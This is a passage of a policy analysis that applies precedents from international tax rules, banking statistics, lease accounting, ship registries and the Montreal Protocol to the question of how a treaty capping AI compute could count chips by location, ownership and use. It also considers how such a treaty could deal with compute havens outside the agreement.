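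A company normally owes tax on its profit in the country where it is resident. Countries decide residence by where a company is incorporated or where its managers run it, two of the tests of corporate nationality described earlier. If two countries use different tests, a company may be resident in neither. A US Senate inquiry found in 2013 that one of Apple's Irish subsidiaries was not tax resident in any country. It was incorporated in Ireland but managed from the United States, and Ireland based residence on management while the United States based it on incorporation. Ireland changed its rule for new companies in 2015.

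Tax treaties usually have a tie-breaker for companies that both countries claim. Many older treaties assign the company to the country from which managers run the business. Since 2017 the model treaty of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax rules, has left the decision to the two countries' tax authorities. The company can lose the treaty's benefits until they agree. A compute treaty could put similar pressure on governments by counting disputed chips toward both states until they agreed.

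Another country can tax part of the profit if the company has a permanent establishment there, a fixed place of business such as a branch or a factory. Under the OECD's commentary, a server can qualify even if no staff work there, provided the company has the server at its own disposal. A company that only hosts its website on someone else's server doesn't create a permanent establishment by doing so. So if the firm from A owned Site 2 directly, H could probably tax the profit it made there. B's laboratory, which only rents computing time over the internet, would probably owe H no tax on its profits.

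Large companies more often own foreign sites through local subsidiaries, and the prices that parts of the group charge each other then determine where the profit appears. Suppose a subsidiary in H spends €900 million a year running a data centre and sells all the computing time to its parent in A. If it charges €1 billion, H can tax a profit of €100 million. If it charges €920 million, H can tax only €20 million, although the group's total profit is the same.

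Tax authorities require an arm's-length price, the price two independent companies would have agreed on. They can check the price of an hour on a standard chip against what other cloud companies charge. It is much harder to check the price of a patent or a search algorithm that nobody else sells, so companies have often moved such assets to low-tax countries.

### Amount A and sales without a local office

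A streaming service can sell subscriptions in a country where it has no office, staff or servers. Under the traditional rules, it has no permanent establishment there, so the country can't tax its profit. Several governments responded with taxes on digital revenue. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, and the United States threatened tariffs in return.

*The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* (OECD, 2023) sets out Amount A, a proposal to replace such taxes with a new right to tax the largest companies where they sell. Amount A covers groups with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10% of revenue, but excludes some industries, such as mining and defence. A country qualifies for a share if the group earns at least €1 million from customers there, or €250,000 if the country's GDP is below €40 billion. The group doesn't need a physical presence there.

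Take a group with €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit. A profit of 10% of revenue would be €10 billion, so the calculation is:

Profit above the 10% margin: €30 billion − €10 billion = €20 billion

Profit assigned to market countries: 25% × €20 billion = €5 billion

Share of a country with 8% of the group's revenue: 8% × €5 billion = €400 million

If that country taxed profits at 25%, it would collect €100 million. It would collect less if it already taxed some of the same excess profit, for example through a local sales subsidiary. Other countries would have to give matching relief so that the group wasn't taxed twice, starting with those where its profits are highest relative to its payroll and depreciation. These are typically the countries where it holds its patents and software.

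Amount A assigns revenue to the country where the end customer uses the product. If a company can't tell where some of its revenue comes from, that revenue goes to developing countries by default. This benefits them because profit brings tax revenue. The same default for chips under a cap would penalise them, because each chip counted uses up quota.

The reversal also makes a cap harder to enforce. Two tax authorities often want to tax the same profit, and either may challenge a company that hides some of it. Under a compute cap, a company and its government can both gain from a low count, so mainly rival states have a reason to look for missing chips.

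The filing procedure for Amount A would carry over easily to chips. A multinational group would file a single Amount A return with a lead tax authority, usually in its parent's country, and that authority would pass the return on to every country affected. A hyperscaler could likewise file one worldwide declaration of its chips, and each host country could check the part about its own territory.

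### Why Amount A has not taken effect

The convention can enter into force only if at least 30 states ratify it, including the home states of at least 60% of the groups expected to fall within its scope. The 60% condition is measured in points. Ratifying states need 600 of the 999 points, and the United States has 486, so the convention can't enter into force without it. Such a condition prevents an agreement from starting without the state that matters most, but it also gives that state a veto.

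The OECD published the text in October 2023 without opening it for signature, because Brazil, Colombia and India still disagreed with some provisions, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Negotiators missed their target of holding a signing ceremony by the end of June 2024. In January 2025 Donald Trump declared that the OECD's global tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it.

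The failure suggests that agreeing on a detailed method doesn't bring ratification closer if the method takes tax revenue, or computing power, from the state that can veto it. It is little evidence of whether the formula would work.

### Dividing a company's profit by formula

Formulary apportionment goes further than Amount A. It disregards internal prices, adds up a group's whole profit and uses a formula to divide it among jurisdictions. American states have long applied this method to companies that operate in more than one state. Their traditional formula gives equal weight to a company's property, payroll and sales.

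Suppose a company earns €300 million in two states, P and Q, and P has 80% of its property, 80% of its payroll and 50% of its sales. P's share is the average of the three, 70%, so P can tax €210 million. If the company moves half of its P payroll to Q, the calculation becomes:

(80% + 40% + 50%) ÷ 3 ≈ 56.7%

P can then tax only €170 million. Including payroll in the formula therefore works partly as a tax on employing people in P.

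Austan Goolsbee and Edward Maydew estimated in 2000 that cutting the weight on payroll from a third to a quarter raised an average state's manufacturing employment by about 1.1%. Kimberly Clausing's 2016 study used later data and found much less sensitivity, so the size of the effect is uncertain. States still acted on the incentive, and most now use sales alone. A company can't easily move its customers to a low-tax state, but it can sell to an independent distributor there that resells the goods. A broker from H who rents chips for B's laboratory would exploit a use count in the same way.

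An equal-weight formula for chips would average the totals by location, ownership and use. Each chip that B's laboratory rented at Site 2 would add only a third of a chip to B's total, because neither the host nor the owner is from B. With 50,000 H100-equivalents of unused quota, the laboratory could rent 150,000. A single ceiling on the sum of the three totals would have the same weakness.

### The 15% minimum tax and the American exemption

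The global minimum tax (Pillar Two) has progressed further than Amount A because countries can adopt it through their own laws. It applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% tax on its profit in a country, governments can collect the difference.

Suppose a group earns €200 million in a country where it pays 9%. Leaving aside a deduction for payroll and physical assets, the top-up is:

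(15% − 9%) × €200 million = €12 million

The low-tax country can collect the €12 million itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule". The accountancy firm RSM gives the same order. A low-tax country therefore gains little by leaving the money uncollected. A compute agreement could work the same way, so that any chips the host state doesn't count would be added to another state's total.

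The United States agreed to the minimum tax in concept but never enacted the OECD's model rules, according to the law firm Fenwick. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the G7 governments agreed in June 2025 to exclude American groups from part of the tax, on the grounds that US law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement. Groups from other countries can qualify if their home country's tax system meets the conditions, but at that point only the US system did, according to RSM.

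For financial years from 1 January 2026, groups with an American parent can opt out of both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. They still owe any top-up tax that the low-tax country imposes (EY, 2026). In the example, that country could still collect €12 million from an American group. If it did not, no other country could collect the money under these two rules, though the group might owe something under America's own minimum taxes.

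An equivalent exemption would weaken a compute agreement far more, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. B could reasonably accept it only if A's own law limited those chips as strictly as the treaty would and B could verify that.

### Bank loans by location and nationality

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, has to classify loans that involve several countries. BIS (2024) gives the example of a German bank whose London office lends to borrowers in Brazil. The loans appear in three sets of figures:

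| BIS series | Where the loans appear |
|---|---|
| Consolidated | German banks' claims on Brazil, whichever office made them |
| Locational, by residence | Claims on Brazil of all banks in the United Kingdom |
| Locational, by nationality | Cross-border claims of German banks' offices in the United Kingdom |

The first series omits London, the second omits the bank's nationality, and the third omits Brazil. Since 2013 the BIS has also collected data that combine all three.

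The bank's location corresponds closely to the chips' host state, its nationality to the owner's home state, and the borrower's country to the renter's state. A treaty's technical body could keep one entry for ByteDance's planned cluster at Aolani, with Malaysia, Singapore and China in separate columns, and calculate the territory, ownership and use ledgers from the same entries. Officials who found a mistake in the number of chips would then need to correct it only once to update all three ledgers.

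The history of the nationality figures resembles the growth of offshore computing. According to McGuire, von Peter and Zhu (2024), banks expanded in foreign financial centres in the 1970s, and central banks and regulators responded by asking them to consolidate their accounts. Companies now also borrow through affiliates abroad. *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (2026) uses nationality data to find out who is really borrowing and lending. An inspector would have to do the same to link Nscale's customer Spring to ByteDance.

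The BIS's consolidated banking statistics give a bank the nationality of its controlling parent. After a takeover, the bank's nationality changes if a different country becomes the group-level supervisor, according to the BIS's *Frequently asked questions and reporting examples*. The statistics also leave out loans between a bank's own offices. A use ledger would also need to leave out invoices within a cloud company.

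Banking statistics are good evidence that parallel accounts are practical to keep. They are weaker evidence that companies would report honestly if the accounts were used to enforce a cap, because the statistics don't limit how much a country may lend, and moving a loan from one column to another doesn't put a government over a ceiling.

### Who owns a leased machine

National accounts, the statistics used to calculate GDP, assign leased equipment to its economic owner, even if someone else is the legal owner. The economic owner is the company that bears the risks and receives the rewards of owning the equipment.

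Under an operating lease, the lessor (the company that rents the equipment out) is both the legal and the economic owner. The UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025) treats the lessor's duty to maintain and repair the equipment as one sign of such a lease. The equipment stays on the lessor's balance sheet, and the customer's payments count as payments for a service. Under a financial lease, statisticians record the equipment as the customer's and treat the lessor as having lent the money to buy it.

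Most chip rentals would be operating leases or ordinary services under this test, because the cloud company repairs the machines, can rent them to someone else afterwards and loses money if a newer chip makes them obsolete. Site 2 would therefore belong to A's firm.

A contract that ran for most of the chips' useful life and let the renter buy them cheaply at the end would look more like a financial lease. A treaty could use the same distinction to catch purchases disguised as rentals. Alibaba's large reported deposits with Megaspeed would justify a closer look.

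The length of a lease doesn't reliably show whether it is financial or operating. *Economic Ownership in the Context of Financial and Operating Lease Transactions*, from a task team working on International Monetary Fund (IMF) standards, found that operating leases on aircraft usually last about 10 years and financial leases about 12. A Russian co-author proposed treating every lease of a year or more as financial, which would have been simpler to apply. The others rejected this because it would have made almost all operating leases on aircraft financial. For chips, the same rule would also encourage laboratories to sign contracts just under a year long.

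Company accounts now follow a different rule from national accounts. Since 2019, the international accounting standard IFRS 16 has required customers to record a "right-to-use" asset for most leases longer than 12 months, while the lessor of an operating lease still records the equipment itself. The IMF's *Financial and Operating Leases* recommends that statisticians not adopt this rule, partly to avoid counting assets twice. An inspector who added up leased servers from the customer's and the lessor's balance sheets would count them twice.

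Economic ownership also doesn't reliably show who uses a chip. A laboratory that rents 24,000 chips for three months bears none of the risk that they lose value, but it decides what they compute.

### Ireland's 26% growth in 2015

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported that the economy had grown by 26.3% in 2015, from about €193 billion to €244 billion in constant prices. Employment rose by only 2.6%, according to the CSO's *Ireland’s Economic Growth Figures* (2016).

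OECD (2016) traces most of the jump in Irish GDP to a number of large multinationals that moved intellectual property, such as patents, to Ireland, largely because of its low corporate tax. The Irish companies then hired manufacturers abroad to make products based on that property, and statisticians correctly applied the rules in counting the value added toward Irish GDP. Legal ownership alone wouldn't have been enough, but decisions about the assets also appeared to have moved to Ireland.

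Eurostat (2016), the EU's statistics office, found the revision to Irish GDP plausible and expected the higher level to be permanent. Ireland's Central Statistics Office doesn't identify companies, but economists attribute much of the increase to Apple.

Most of the new output did not become income for people in Ireland. GDP rose 32.4% in current prices, but net national income, which excludes profits owed to foreigners and depreciation, rose only 6.4%. Households' disposable income rose 5.3%.

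The CSO kept publishing GDP under the international rules and added a second measure, modified gross national income. In 2025 it was €334 billion, or 55.4% of GDP, according to the CSO's *GNI* and De-Globalised Results*. The calculation starts from gross national income of €430 billion and subtracts these amounts, in billions of euros:

430.0 − 69.4 − 16.3 − 10.3 = 334.0

The three deductions are depreciation on imported research services and traded intellectual property, the income of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland, and depreciation on leased aircraft.

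GDP and domestic activity still diverge. CSO (2026) reported that GDP fell by 7.0% in the first quarter of 2026, while a measure of domestic demand rose by 0.3%.

A compute total could jump even further. If a treaty counted chips by their owner's place of incorporation, Google could add its 5 million H100-equivalents to Ireland's total by transferring ownership to an Irish subsidiary, without moving the chips. Counting by ultimate parent would prevent this, but a merger or a new headquarters could still suddenly shift a large owner's chips from one country's total to another's.

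Ireland could respond by publishing a second number because no treaty limited its GDP. A compute agreement would need to include any such corrections from the start. If a company's restructuring pushed a state over its cap, the state's rivals would have reason to oppose a later adjustment, even if its laboratories had gained no computing power.

### Why a chip is harder to divide than profit

Tax rules can give several countries a share of one company's profit because money is divisible. A country with the right to tax €400 million of that profit can collect and spend the tax without asking the others.

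Site 2 can be divided only for accounting purposes. The equal-weight formula would assign about 33,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents to A, 47,000 to H and 20,000 to B. But if H's police took over the site in working order, H would have all 100,000. An operator can share computing time among customers, and even split one chip among several of them, but it still controls how much each customer gets.

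Tax authorities also have time to correct mistakes. Under the Amount A convention, a related dispute could go to a binding panel if two tax authorities hadn't resolved it within two years. The panel would have one official from each authority, two independent experts and an independent chair. If it decided that a country had taken too much tax, the company could get the excess back.

A compute treaty could use a similar panel, but if the panel took two years to decide that disputed chips should have counted toward B, B's laboratory would already have trained its model on them. The treaty would therefore need a provisional rule that assigned disputed chips to a country on the day they were switched on.

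## Compute havens outside an agreement

Even a provisional rule for disputed chips would bind only countries that had signed the agreement. A compute haven is a country outside the agreement, or a member that enforces it laxly, where companies can install chips, or register ownership of them, to avoid a cap. In the examples below, the haven is a non-party called N.

### Three ways to use a haven

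A company from a capped country can ship its own chips to a data centre in N. It can also leave the chips where they are and sell them on paper to a company registered in N. Or it can own no chips and rent computing time from a provider in N. The counting rules catch different methods:

| Method | Location | Ownership | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's firm installs its own chips in N and uses them itself | Missed | Counts toward A | Counts toward A |
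| A's firm sells Site 1 to a company in N and leases it back | Counts toward A | Counts toward A only if inspectors trace the buyer to a parent in A | Counts toward A |
| B's laboratory rents chips that a company from N owns in N | Missed | Missed | Counts toward B |

The control basis usually follows territory, so it would miss the same chips as the location basis.

Suppose N hosts 100,000 H100-equivalents that belong to a company from N, and B's laboratory rents all of them for a year. If nothing changes at the four original sites, the totals are:

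| Basis | A | H | B | N (no cap) | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 800,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Majority ownership | 900,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Use | 800,000 | 40,000 | 410,000 | 0 | 1,250,000 |

B's total stays at 200,000 when counted by location or by ownership, which is 50,000 under its cap of 250,000. It rises from 310,000 to 410,000 when counted by use, which is 160,000 over the cap.

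The 410,000 figure assumes that N's company discloses its customer. A provider in a member state would have to report the rental, but N's company has no such duty. B's government could order the laboratory to declare the contract, but B benefits from a low count. If the laboratory also kept quiet, B's total by use would stay at 310,000. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that the United States and its partners align their customer checks. This would help among the partners but wouldn't oblige a provider in N to check its customers.

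The use basis also has a gap. If a company from N rented 100,000 of the chips at Site 1, the computing time on those chips would move from A's total to N's, which has no cap. A's firms could then install 100,000 more chips at home, even if the customer was a front for one of those firms. Time that non-party customers rent should therefore still count toward the chip owner's home state.

### Would companies build there?

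For an AI data centre, cheap electricity is a weaker attraction than the chance to open quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre and finds that power generally costs less than 10% of annual revenue in the United States. Each extra year before opening costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the roughly $10 billion the data centre is worth over its life. A typical large project takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

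A company with no quota left at home would lose the whole $10 billion unless it built in N. The provider there could bring in about $160 million a month. In the same model, a 100-megawatt site full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity, and N's site would need about 80 megawatts if it used B200s. N's government would get only a fraction of that revenue, mainly in taxes, because the chips are so expensive.

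The Gulf states have the capital and ambition to become compute havens. Egan puts the cross-border AI investments in Saudi Arabia's May 2025 deal with the United States at over $80 billion. But war has made the region riskier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short conflict would leave returns in the Emirates 1.7% below those in the United States, and a long one 7.8% below. In Southeast Asia, Chinese companies already rent compute in Malaysia, which shows demand. But data centres in both regions rely heavily on American-designed chips, so a country that wants to host them may have to join an agreement.

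The chip supply chain is the main obstacle to a haven. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants support, according to Scher and colleagues. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. N would need new chips every few years as the old ones failed or became outdated. A site that draws 80 megawatts would also be very hard to hide.

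Chinese-made chips are the most likely way around a refusal to supply N. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80% of the computing power of an H100, so N would need about 125,000 of them for its site. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. N's site would use about a fifth of those, and Chinese companies want the same chips. On these figures, China could equip one or two havens of this size but couldn't replace Nvidia for every non-party.

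Havens are therefore much more likely if China stays outside the agreement. If it joined, the same export rules would cover its chips. MIRI argues in a post on non-parties that a coalition of China, the United States and its close allies would make it almost impossible for any other country to produce the most advanced AI hardware.

### Refusing chips to non-parties

Article VI of the MIRI draft would establish a presumption of denial for selling non-parties AI chips or the equipment to make them, and a presumption of approval for chip sales between members. Sending non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology would also require authorisation. That includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so officials would have to track a lot of trade unrelated to AI.

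Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, would instead bar a state from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its regulation of the most advanced AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a softer limit in the form of quotas for individual buyers, which would take development needs into account as well as safety. A university in N could then buy some chips, but someone would have to check that it kept them and how it used them.

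A refusal works against all the chips N might acquire, whether for its own laboratories or for foreign customers. It does not affect chips already in N, and a government could stockpile more while other governments were still negotiating. Smugglers would also profit. Egan warns that relying too much on restrictions can alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains, which would eventually make refusals less effective.

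### Charging members for what they do in N

Members could instead leave N alone and count the chips their own companies own or rent there. The 100,000 chips in the example would count toward B. If A's firm put its own chips in N, they would count toward A.

This removes the advantage of using a haven but doesn't limit N itself. If a laboratory from N trained its own models on the chips, no member's total would change. Members that see N as a possible rival would still need to restrict its chip supply. A charge also works only if members find out what their companies do abroad. The MIRI post proposes adding legal duties on people and companies not to assist banned research anywhere. These could make a laboratory's staff more reluctant to hide a contract, at least one for a banned training run.

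A top-up rule like the one in the global minimum tax would assign to a member the chips that N leaves out. They could count toward the home state of the owner's ultimate parent or, if that state is not a member, toward the renter's state, and failing that, toward the state whose company sold the chips. In the example, the owner is from N, so the 100,000 chips would count toward B, the renter's state. If nobody could identify the renter and a company from A had sold the chips, they would count toward A, and A's total by location would rise to 900,000.

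A would then have a strong reason to vet its customers in N and find out who rents the chips. B's laboratory would have an equally strong reason to hide, because any chips it rented secretly would count against a rival's quota. The technical body would need the power to move the chips to B's total, with a penalty, once someone proved who had rented them.

### Giving non-parties a reason to join

MIRI's post suggests letting new members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Richer members would also share the cost of monitoring, which is large relative to a small country's economy. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that accept common safety rules. Those countries could choose from subsidised models, computing capacity reserved for running them, training or cash.

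O'Keefe warns that a country might take the chips or models and then leave the agreement. Computing time in another member's data centre is safer to offer than hardware, because the host can end access if the recipient leaves. But depending on a host is less attractive to a government that wants its own data centres. If N joined as a host, it would need a cap of at least 100,000 for its existing site, and other members would have to accept that as part of the worldwide total.

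### Ships under flags of convenience

Shipping has had havens for decades. Owners can register a ship in a country they have almost no connection with and fly its flag, known as a flag of convenience. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN trade agency UNCTAD, reports that Greek owners had the largest fleet at the start of 2026, followed by Chinese and Japanese owners. The largest registers were in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which together held about 45% of the world's carrying capacity (1,115 million of 2,500 million deadweight tonnes). Only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

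The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define one. A 1986 UN convention that would have tightened the requirement never entered into force. Governments have made more progress by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. Some of the main shipping conventions require members to treat ships from non-members no more favourably than members' ships, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in a country that hasn't joined.

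The Paris MoU is an agreement between European countries and Canada to coordinate these inspections. In 2025 its inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections, found faults in 9,879 of them, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans from the region's ports, according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). Detention rates vary enormously by flag:

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate |
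|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 29% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% |

The three largest registers are all on the organisation's White List of flags with good records. The International Chamber of Shipping, an industry body, also rates them well, finding at most one possible weakness out of 19 for each, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). A large register has a commercial reason to maintain standards, because detentions delay its customers and cost them money.

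Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so the rates don't describe whole fleets. Asian and Pacific authorities made a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports that the organisation credits its work with reducing accidents because the accident rate correlates strongly with the detention rate. Better ships or training could have lowered both, so these figures don't prove that inspections made shipping safer.

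Inspectors can't check ships that never enter their ports. The heads of the Paris MoU have acknowledged "inherent limitations" in dealing with ships that use false flags or belong to the shadow fleets that avoid its ports (Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body*). The UN's shipping agency is working on guidelines for ship registration, partly to counter fraud, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

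A data centre in N may depend on members' customers, banks and spare parts, much as a foreign ship depends on access to their ports. Members could forbid their companies to deal with the data centre unless it let inspectors count the chips and see who was renting them. The company in the example would find it hard to refuse inspection, because all its revenue from the site comes from B's laboratory. A site that served only N's own firms could ignore the rule if it had enough chips and spare parts.

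The shipping precedent therefore supports making access to members' markets conditional on inspection. It is less useful for national totals, because port inspectors check a ship's condition but do not change its nationality. A Greek-owned ship registered in Liberia still counts toward Liberia's fleet after it passes inspection.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its negotiators worried that factories would move to countries that hadn't joined and export from there, a form of leakage that can also occur under carbon rules. The treaty therefore required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties by 1990 and, after an amendment, to stop exporting them to non-parties from 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports from non-parties of listed products containing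 the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

A non-party could avoid the restrictions if the members decided that it was complying with the limits and had supplied the data to show it. A compute treaty could copy this exception, so that N could keep buying chips if it let inspectors in and stayed under an agreed ceiling.

When the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, its 30 or so members accounted for about four-fifths of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. By 2009 every UN member state had joined. Parties have cut their use of these chemicals by about 98% from 1990 levels.

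It is hard to tell how much the trade limits contributed. Writers on the Protocol often cite South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars and joined in 1992, as a country persuaded by the threat of restrictions. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. Developing countries with low consumption also had ten extra years to comply. Substitutes for CFCs were becoming available too, whereas laboratories have no comparable substitute for AI chips.

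The members also considered banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards that manufacturers had cleaned with a CFC. In 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible, largely because such goods were hard to identify. An AI model trained in N is also hard to identify, since nothing in the file reliably shows which chips trained it or where. MIRI's post recommends banning imports of AI services developed in non-parties. A ban might work against a well-known company from N that sold its services openly, but B's laboratory could download a model from N and claim to have trained it at home.

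The Protocol is therefore better evidence for restricting the supply of chips than for restricting trade in models. It also suggests combining restrictions with money and extra time for poorer countries.

### What non-parties could object to

A treaty can't bind N without its consent, so N could call these measures an attempt to regulate it anyway. The members could reply that they are only controlling their own exports and companies. That reply is reasonable when N can buy elsewhere, but weaker if every major supplier takes part. *The Global Compute Cartel*, a post in karimalmansour's personal newsletter, already objects to the prospect of US approval for large computing projects anywhere in the world. The proposal in MIRI's post would allow members to disrupt or sabotage prohibited research in non-parties, which would be far harder to reconcile with N's sovereignty than refusing to sell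 it chips.

N might also need chips for hospitals, universities or models in local languages. Treaty caps based on the chips each country already had would favour those that built first. O'Keefe notes that some in the Global South feel earlier benefit-sharing schemes, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, fell short of their aspirations. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* similarly argues that partner countries in a US-led coalition on technology supply chains need real commitments from the United States "rather than just one-way supplication".

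The strongest complaint may be about who makes the rules. As long as the United States and China are the only members of the MIRI draft's Executive Council, its active decisions require both to agree, and either can veto a decision by the technical body. If N joined and later needed a higher cap, either country could presumably block it. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more say. If its members can't reach consensus on tighter limits, they need a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others.

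A similar vote on caps would give N a better reason to join, but the United States and China would have to give up their vetoes on caps. The exception for compliant non-parties would let them keep those vetoes. N could buy chips without signing the treaty, but it would have to follow rules it had no vote on.
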